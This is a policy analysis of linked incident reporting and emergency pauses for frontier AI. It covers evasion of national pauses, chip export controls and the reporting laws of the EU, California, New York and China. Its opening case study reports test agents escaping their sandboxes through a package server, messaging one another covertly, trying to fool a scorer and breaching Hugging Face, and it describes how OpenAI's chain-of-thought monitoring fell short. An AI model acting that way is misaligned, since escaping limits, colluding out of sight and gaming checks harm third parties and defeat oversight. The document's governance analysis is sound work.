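# Linked Incident Reporting and Emergency Pauses for Frontier AI Across Developers, Governments and International Bodies

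## What would a linked reporting and pause system do?

A linked incident reporting and pause system is a proposed arrangement between the companies that build the most capable AI models, the national regulators that supervise them, and an international body. Members would warn one another quickly enough that a danger found in one place could stop the same dangerous work in all of them. No such system exists. Companies can switch off their own models, and a few governments require reports of serious accidents, but no agreed rule requires one company to stop work after an alarm at another. A break-in in July 2026 shows fairly concretely what is missing.

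### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools) has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no route to the internet. They found one through a server that supplied software packages to all the sandboxes. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI said the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, taken full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories.

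The best outside evidence on scale comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered how to leave one another messages on the package server, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had unsolvable tasks, and they were mainly looking for information that would help them fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

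OpenAI had warnings from late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to the ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the package server, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of that response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant.

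Hugging Face detected the intruder but could not identify it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, wrote that it did not know which model was behind them, and said it had informed law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's responders did not find Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored until after a new alarm on 19 July. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and had also found OpenAI's server name in its investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had, as The Record noted in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

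For roughly a week, one company had evidence of a break-in and another could have shut it down, but neither realized this. During that time, agents were working their way into OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

The evidence for what OpenAI knew, and when, is OpenAI's own account, because METR did not investigate the company's detection and response. The episode also supports fast reporting more strongly than it supports an international pause. On 27 June OpenAI had both an alarm and a way to stop the attack, and no one in another country needed to stop anything. The argument for a wider link is more indirect. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the weeks that followed, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Several developers had a similar weakness, so an early alert from any one of them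 might have helped the others.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to describing the event as "rogue" AI or "loss of human control". She argued in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function on a task that OpenAI had itself assigned. She has a point about the wording. If loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it, the July event was a borderline case. OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what was happening, but it took more than a week to find out. Whatever the event is called, it was an incident, because the agents escaped the limits set for them and harmed a third party.

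### What a pause acts on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. A developer, usually a company, produces such a model in a training run, a very large computation that sets the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run it. Compute means the chips and processing time together, and people often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Deployment means running a finished model, either for users or inside the developer's organisation.

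A pause can apply to training, deployment, or both. The model that did most of the damage in July was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Some of the early escapes happened during training runs, and the attack itself happened during tests. A pause that covered only products on sale would have missed nearly all of this activity.

A national regulator is a public authority with legal power over developers in its territory. Depending on the law, it may demand reports, impose fines or order a stop. In a linked system, an international body is an organisation that governments set up to receive alerts from several countries and pass them on. It has only the powers its member governments give it, and in other fields these have often been few.

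### Pause, slowdown and halt

People often mean different things by "pausing AI." An emergency pause responds to a particular finding and stops specified training or deployment for hours to weeks, and everyone involved expects the work to restart. A negotiated slowdown covers the whole field and lasts months or years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one in September 2026 to allow time to understand new risks, and his backers included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. A long-term halt has no fixed end. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of present methods, argues for one in the *Summary* of its 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. It says a halt would have to be lasting, global and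 enforceable, but many narrow uses of AI, such as those in medicine, could continue.

A linked system would use emergency pauses, and arguments about the other two do not automatically apply to them. The common objection to a halt, that it would forgo years of benefits, has little force against a four-day stop. A four-day stop can keep a known danger from getting worse while people find out what happened, but it cannot give science time to catch up with the systems, which is what advocates of a halt want.

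However, an emergency pause is harder to separate from a slowdown than these definitions suggest. The Decoder reported METR's estimate that fully investigating an agent's misbehaviour, down to the training that caused it, could take weeks or months. If the pause can end only once somebody understands the cause, it could easily last as long as a slowdown. MIRI would welcome that, since it regards a short pause as a chance to put a long moratorium in place. A government that does not want a moratorium will see that chance as a reason to refuse the short pause. Much of the difficulty in designing an emergency pause is making it credible that the pause will end.

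### The five links

A linked system has five steps: detect, report, decide, stop and resume. The July incident tested each step inside a single company, which is easier than coordinating them across organizations.

Detection means noticing that a model has caused harm or escaped its limits. OpenAI's tools did this on 27 June but then missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. Hugging Face detected it with the help of a language model that sifted its security data. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it also says it used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitor for the retrospective review, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a new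 incident.

Reporting gets the finding to someone who can use it. The late-May observation never reached the people handling the July response, let alone another company. A California emergency official told a state hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's frontier AI law, Mission Local reported. OpenAI disclosed the event voluntarily, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September the company promised to publish such incidents more systematically, including ones that harmed nobody. That promise is also voluntary, and a public write-up months later (two of the first six cases dated from May) doesn't serve the same purpose as an alert that reaches other developers the same day.

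Somebody then has to decide whether the finding amounts to a trigger, the agreed condition for a pause. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff judged that it did not. Under the company's new procedure, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it is false. A 30-minute default is workable inside one firm, but when a regulator makes the decision, or several countries have to accept one another's judgement, the process depends on law and trust as well as speed.

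OpenAI took ten days to stop one family of its own models on its own systems, even though it had every reason to hurry. The alarm of 19 July went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to shut down the test runs at 17:37. In the hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud and took full control of a machine underneath their sandboxes. Staff reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down by 23 July. The company ended training and all other use of the model on 25 July, then found another version from the same family, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. Any estimate of how fast a stop could spread across companies and borders should probably start from those ten days.

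Resumption was the last step to fail before the attack. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, two days after it discovered the administrator-level compromise, having closed the holes it knew about. On 8 July, agents got back onto the open internet through a different hole. Resumption conditions, which set out what a developer must show before restarting paused work, therefore have to cover more than the repair of the last fault. But the METR estimate suggests that participants would not accept conditions that require complete understanding.

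Single companies have had plans for much of this for some time. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, for one developer dealing with its own deployed model. Its four stages are prepare, monitor and analyse, execute, and recover and follow up. A linked system has to treat reporting and deciding as separate steps because the organisation that sees the damage may have no control over the model, as happened with Hugging Face.

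A linked system would supplement a company's own off switch with warnings from outside and a matching pause at its competitors, so that pausing does not simply hand the work to a rival. It would also extend the effect of a country's off switch to similar training runs and copies of the weights abroad, where that country's orders do not apply.

### Where the idea came from

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which drew 31,810 signatures. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking labs to end all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. The signatories wanted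 a public and verifiable pause but did not explain how to verify it, and the leading labs kept training. Researchers then proposed pauses tied to tests, in which developers would agree in advance to stop together if a model showed dangerous capabilities. By 2025 MIRI had shifted the emphasis from pausing to being able to pause. Its "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down unsafe AI projects, which governments could build before they agree on whether to use it. "We're not there yet", Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca. In 2026 the idea reached legislators with a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Anthropic called for an option to pause that June, and more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's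 *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a pause, which they said do not yet exist, but did not ask for a pause itself.

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). A registry would be useful even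 if he is right, since engineers learn from failures that others report. But it would supply only the reporting part of a linked system, and would do so slowly because it records past incidents. It would not by itself give anyone the power to stop a training run.

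## Can a pause in one country be evaded?

The argument for linking national pauses starts from a doubt about what one country can achieve alone. It has four premises.

Premise 1: A national order binds only the people, companies and machines that the country's law can reach.

Premise 2: Developers outside that reach can carry on the paused work, or something close to it.

Premise 3: Some of them will want to, because they gain ground while others stand still.

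Premise 4: The danger that led to the pause crosses borders, so it matters little where the work happens.

Conclusion: A pause in one country moves or delays the danger but does not remove it.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, although a country's law can apply well beyond its borders. Premise 2 depends on who has the chips and the skill, premise 3 on what each country expects to gain, and premise 4 on what triggered the pause. None of the four implies that a delay is worthless, so concluding that a national pause is pointless requires a further argument.

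Evasion means continuing paused work by moving it, hiding it, or leaving it to someone the pause doesn't cover. Leaving it to someone else need not involve cheating.

### A rival abroad carries on

When a government orders its own developers to stop, a developer in another country can keep training without breaking any law or commitment. The pausing government cannot give that developer orders, but it may control some of its supplies. Under a US rule that remains in force, an advanced chip subject to American export controls stays subject to them after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The US government can therefore slow a foreign developer's growth by refusing export licences, but this does not affect the chips the developer is already running.

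China is the United States' main foreign rival, and it has far less AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research organisation that tracks AI models and chips, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025. The Chinese ownership figure excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, both of which are substantial. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.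 An older Epoch AI count, which measured the performance of AI chip clusters in May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%.

A share of that size is still enough to remain competitive. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed them by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

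An American order would also bind the leading company's domestic competitors, who could continue the work if that company alone paused voluntarily.

### A developer moves its own work

A developer under a pause order might instead continue through a foreign subsidiary or in a foreign data centre. The government has more leverage in this case, because it has power over the parent company and can write the order to follow ownership across borders. A US trade rule that took effect on 29 September 2025 did this by extending the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned by half or more. According to *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025), the government suspended the rule in November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect, until 10 November 2026. The suspension followed trade talks with China, which suggests that a government can give up an ownership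 test in negotiations soon after writing it.

Even when governments keep ownership tests, founders can rearrange who owns what, and engineers can resign and join a foreign firm that the order does not cover. The host country may also refuse to help enforce the order.

The practical obstacles to evading a pause are probably greater than the legal ones. A frontier training run needs a very large cluster, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all their compute from cloud companies. Most large cloud companies are American, so a developer trying to escape a US order would often need chips from another company under US authority. Moving a run abroad would hardly be worthwhile to avoid a pause of a few days, though it might be for a pause of a year.

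### A customer rents chips remotely

A company can use a chip without owning it or being in the same country. For years US rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but apparently not from renting time on them elsewhere. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, that export controls did not cover this service because a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to its user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

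*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and about a third of the compute the country could use to train its most advanced models. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative.

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule that it said was meant to keep companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives access to more than a set amount of computing power to companies with a parent in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries. That amount is very small by frontier standards. ChinaTalk puts it at about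 760 H100s, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

The drafters evidently considered evasion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the rule adds together linked data centres that share work, and covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese one. It also applies to chips already installed if the data centre's owner starts using them for a restricted customer. An operator that cannot or will not say who its customers are is presumed to be breaking the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

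This rule is good evidence on premise 2, although it concerns competition with China and does not pause anything. The US government judged that customers were evading a control that covered only physical chips by using chips over a network.

The rule also has gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm could still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. It also exempts computing used only to recommend products or content. One customer, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides 69% of the revenue of the firm that runs the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and BIS would have to check what such a customer really does with the chips. WilmerHale questions whether existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which the House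 passed in January 2026 but which has not become law.

Licences and 90-day deadlines suit trade policy but would be far too slow for an emergency pause. The data-centre control also depends on whether a customer's parent company is in China or another listed country, so an American developer that rented chips in Johor to evade an American pause would not trigger it. A pause order would need its own provision for that case. A government can more easily enforce a pause on data centres within its own borders because, with the right legal powers, it can order their owners to cut off every customer, foreign or not.

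### Copies of the weights run elsewhere

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. If the developer holds every copy, an order to the developer is enough to pause the model, and this seems to have been the case for OpenAI's research prototype in the July incident. An order cannot stop the use of a copy that a thief has taken abroad, or recall weights that the developer has published. The United States had an export control on model weights, but it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework containing the control, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it, as National Law Review reports.

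Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, reported that the lag had averaged four months since January. This figure compares open models with closed ones, so it should not be used as an estimate of the gap between China and the United States. The lag also varies by test, and was about seven months on an Epoch AI benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture.

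How much open models weaken a pause depends on what caused the alarm. If the cause is a mistake in one model's training, a strong open model elsewhere changes little. If the cause is an ability, such as breaking into well-defended servers, a freely available model may well have the same ability a few months later, and an order against closed models would have gained roughly that much time. Running copies on a large scale still takes chips, as ChinaTalk points out about stolen models, so control over data centres gives governments some control over the use of even those weights they cannot recover.

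### How much delay does a lone pause buy?

Suppose the leading country stops all its frontier developers for six months, while its nearest foreign rival, which is four months behind, continues at its usual pace. The table shows progress in months of work at the normal pace, starting from the leader's position on the day the pause begins.

| Months since the pause began | Leader | Rival | World frontier | Frontier with no pause |
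|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

If the leader pauses for six months and a rival four months behind keeps going, the rival catches up after four months and is two months ahead when the leader restarts. The pause delays the world frontier by four months instead of six. In general, a pause of P months delays the frontier by P or the rival's lag in months, G, whichever is smaller. If P is larger, the rival is P − G months ahead when the pause ends.

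This is much more discouraging for long pauses than for short ones. A leader that is four months ahead and pauses for four days delays the frontier by the full four days and stays ahead. Four months is the smallest gap Epoch AI found between the United States and China. At the average gap of seven months, even a six-month American pause would leave American developers a month ahead. A pause by China alone would not delay the frontier, because the frontier is in the United States.

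The calculation assumes that every developer in the leading country stops, and that none of them progresses faster after the pause than before it. The second assumption is doubtful, because researchers who spend six months improving their designs while new chips arrive could make up some of the lost time. The calculation also assumes that the rival's pace doesn't change, but customers, staff and investors might move to the rival during the pause, or the alarm might lead it to stop too. Finally, the calculation measures the gap between countries as a single number of months, although a rival can be level in some abilities and far behind in others.

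The most important assumption is probably that the rival can keep its pace without the leader. Some developers improve their models partly by distillation, training them on the outputs of a better model. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) relays an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the American advantage in training compute would be worth a lead of about 13 months if nobody distilled, and that distillation closes roughly half of that lead. The estimate is second-hand and should be treated as rough.

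A rival that could only copy would catch up with the leader's last available model and then stall. The frontier would be delayed by the full six months, and the leader would restart level with the rival or ahead of it. For an intermediate case, suppose the rival keeps its normal pace until it draws level in month four, then drops to half pace because it has nothing left to copy. It is one month ahead when the leader restarts. The leader catches up in month eight, and from then on the frontier is six months late.

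A small gap between the leader and a rival may mean that the rival is strong and about to overtake, or that it is close only because it has been following the leader. During a pause limited to training, the rival can still copy the leader's released models unless they are also taken offline.

### Would each country rather continue?

Premise 3 is about motives, and a table helps to separate two situations that people tend to confuse. Countries A and B each choose whether to pause. Each cell contains two invented numbers, the first for the outcome's value to A and the second for its value to B.

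| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, x |
| **A continues** | x, 0 | 1, 1 |

The outcome depends on x, the value of continuing while the other country stops. If the lead is valuable and the danger seems modest, x might be 4. If B pauses, A then gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

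Now suppose x is 2, because a country that continues alone is quite likely to suffer the accident itself. A then prefers to pause if B pauses, since 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to continue if B continues. Each country wants to do what the other does, and both would rather pause together. This is an assurance game, and a joint pause can fail if either country doubts that the other will pause.

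Let p be the probability A assigns to B pausing. In the assurance game, pausing is worth 3p to A on average and continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1, so pausing is better when p is above one half. Inspections, shared alerts and any reliable method of detecting hidden training can raise p above that level. In the prisoner's dilemma, continuing is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1, which is one more than pausing at every value of p. Proof that B has stopped would not persuade A to stop, because A would still gain by continuing.

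Countries in a prisoner's dilemma have to change the payoffs for a pause to hold. With these numbers, a penalty of more than 1 for continuing while the other side pauses would be enough, and a threat to withhold chips might serve as that penalty. Expecting future alarms could also help, since a country caught cheating today may find no others willing to pause for it next time.

Information about the danger itself can lower x, unlike information about the other country's behaviour. A government that learns that its own developers' models share a fault has less to gain from running them. This seems to be a good reason to exchange incident reports even between countries that do not trust each other to pause. The information can also have the opposite effect. A government that decides the alarm is false will prefer that both countries continue, and any remaining dispute is then about the facts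 rather than about how to cooperate.

Four extra days of training are worth little, so x is likely to be lower for an emergency pause than for a six-month one.

Companies have a similar incentive to keep developing during a pause, as Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Its own rules had already changed in line with that incentive. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

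The delay example gives some support to that condition, since only a developer with a lead can stop for a while and stay ahead. But a company that mainly wanted to keep going would choose the same condition. The change is better evidence that the incentive exists than that a lone pause would achieve nothing. If the competitor is another American company, one US government order to both companies would remove the difficulty.

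### The case for stopping alone

On Epoch AI's figures, China is the only country that comes near to being able to take over frontier work if the United States stopped, and its own chip industry will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without access to foreign memory chips. China could therefore carry on only at a lag, and with hardware that it partly rents or smuggles from American suppliers. Epoch AI also points out that the top developers do not use a lot of the world's AI compute, so an outsider with money might find chips, but it would still need the people and the methods.

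A national order can also stop the system that is doing the damage. When a single company runs all the agents, as in the July incident, a competent order from its home country is enough, and the evasion argument hardly applies.

The leading country may also pause first to encourage others to join. This works in the assurance game. Once B sees that A has paused, B gets 3 by pausing and 2 by continuing, so it pauses, and A can go first knowing that B will follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, B continues and gets 4. A government may not know which game it is in, but a country with a seven-month lead can find out without losing much of that lead. It could pause for one month, with a published end date and an offer to extend if others join. If nobody does, it restarts still about six months ahead, having lost a month of progress.

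The weak point of this plan is trust. Chip controls are a leading country's main tool against evasion, and the rival is likely to see them as an attack. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, China's Foreign Ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two governments. A country that is cutting off its rival's compute will find it harder to convince that rival that its pause is an invitation.

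### How far does the argument reach?

The evasion argument is strongest against a long national pause meant to keep a dangerous ability out of the world. Such a pause delays the ability by about as long as the nearest foreign rival is behind. For the United States that has meant months, and possibly more if the rival has been copying the leader's work. The argument is weakest when the fault lies in one model and one company holds all the weights. Many alarms will fall between these cases because several developers share a weakness. If some of them are abroad, a national order leaves the weakness in place there, but those developers first need a warning, which a government can send without anyone's agreement to pause.

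The argument is no reason for a government to wait for other countries before it stops a dangerous system at home. It also doesn't show that a linked system would succeed, because work can leave a group of countries much as it leaves a single one. Success depends on how much of the relevant compute and skill the members hold together. The United States and China account for about 82% of the AI compute in Epoch AI's count since 2022, so a link between them would leave few places for the work to go, while a link among all other countries would barely affect frontier development.

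## What must developers report now, to whom and how fast?

A government can warn other countries only about incidents it knows of, so a linked system can't work faster than developers report to their own regulators. As of November 2026, the European Union and California require frontier developers to report incidents. New York has passed a reporting law that takes effect in January 2027, and China has looser rules. None of these laws requires a developer to warn its competitors.

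### The legal duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the Act, sets deadlines in days. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) puts these at 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice Key Takeaways*, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers that don't sign the Code must still report serious incidents and show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

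The two American state laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) and the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), share most of their wording and differ mainly in how quickly developers must report incidents.

China's requirements are less clear. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says that current regulations require incident reporting, but it identifies no deadline or recipient for AI incidents. The emergency guidelines that a national standards committee issued in September 2025 sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, but they are only guidance. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025, give operators one to four hours to report the more serious cases. However, that duty falls on the affected network's operator,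 which may not be the developer of the model that attacked it.

| Regime | Who must report | Who receives it | Deadline | May it go to another government? | In force, November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days | Yes, to foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU (Article 78) | Yes; the Code is voluntary |
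| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | To the US federal government; the law does not mention foreign ones | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | To "other governmental entities"; unclear whether this includes foreign ones | No; starts 1 January 2027 |
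| China's AI rules | Providers of generative AI services | None identified for AI incidents | None identified for AI incidents | Not specified | Yes, but the emergency guidelines are not binding |

The EU duty has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives New York's starting date.

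The 24-hour reports required by the two state laws may not reach the office that handles AI. A developer has to notify whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, and both laws give police and public safety agencies as examples. This makes sense if somebody is about to be hurt, but the agency that receives the most urgent report may have no experience with AI and no instruction to pass the report on.

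New York's law requires every frontier developer to report, but its clause on fines covers only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

### Where the reports go next

The regulators that receive these reports may share them, but they don't have to. California's officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they send a report to the federal government. New York lets its new office decide, and the office may consider the severity of the incident and the need for coordination. Neither state law sets a deadline for passing a report on. A report of a serious incident could therefore reach California's regulator within 15 days but never reach the EU's, even if the developer and both regulators follow the rules.

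Other developers would learn even less. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws, and each will publish only an annual summary that removes names and combines cases. California's first is due in January 2027 and New York's in January 2028. These summaries might help legislators, but they would come too late to warn engineers if agents were escaping through a particular kind of server that week.

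A federal reporting duty could simplify compliance in the United States, because California and New York would both let developers meet a sufficiently strict federal standard instead of the state one. California could accept a federal standard even if it didn't require a report to the state, while New York would still require developers to send it a copy of the federal report at the same time. Congress has not passed such a duty, although the proposed AI Kill Switch Act contains a reporting clause.

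Most other countries have less than this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found marked gaps in exchanging risk information across borders. The assessment would have missed any confidential arrangements, though developers can hardly use reporting channels they don't know about.

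### Two cases measured against the deadlines

California officials judged that the July break-in at Hugging Face fell below their reporting threshold, which for most kinds of incident requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. If all three Western laws had been in force and had covered the break-in, and their reporting periods had started on 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings, the deadlines would have been 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU Code's five-day rule and 4 August in California. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines.

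The delay came earlier, in the 23 days between the security alarm on 27 June and that conversation. A deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten the time it takes to discover an incident.

New York's wording partly addresses this problem. Its 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. On 5 July OpenAI's responders knew that an intruder had administrator control of the package server. If a law had made that reportable, the 72 hours would have ended on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Somebody outside the company would then have known about the unidentified intruder, although a regulator might well have done nothing useful with the report.

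The second case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates given for it still need to be confirmed in the parliamentary record. They place the access on 18 June 2026, OpenAI's discovery of it on an unspecified day in August, and its notice to the Australian government on 10 September. If these are right, OpenAI gave notice 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after discovering it. It would have missed a deadline of 72 hours or five days after discovery, and would have met a 15-day deadline only if it discovered the access on or after 26 August. California's and New York's laws would not have required it to tell Australia.

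Both cases are public, and nobody knows how many others there are. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, pointed out in July that no rules requiring public disclosure were in force. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures by then. KQED cautioned that the other developers' silence did not mean they had had none, and Meta's later disclosure confirmed this.

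### Voluntary channels

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, comes closest to a direct channel between competitors. Its members, which Zhang and colleagues list as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, have agreed to share information about risks and safety. The list includes neither Hugging Face nor any Chinese developer. An agreement to share information also leaves each company to judge what is worth sharing, and OpenAI's staff could not have shared in June what they did not yet understand.

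Some developers have promised to inform governments before anything goes wrong. Google DeepMind's safety policy, for example, commits it to share information with the appropriate authorities when a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, which can happen well before an incident.

In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, a voluntary list of the details that a report should contain. The framework does not carry alerts or set deadlines, but a common format would make reports easier to compare. California and New York ask only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU Code also calls for the chain of events, the model's part in them, the harm, the people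 affected, the corrective actions and the root cause. An official in Brussels might not be able to tell from a Californian report whether European developers had the same weakness.

### What "real-time" could mean

"Real-time" reporting can mean a person sending a report within hours of an incident, a standing feed of test results and safety measurements, or automatic signals from data centres. These differ considerably in what recipients learn from them and in what sensitive information they expose.

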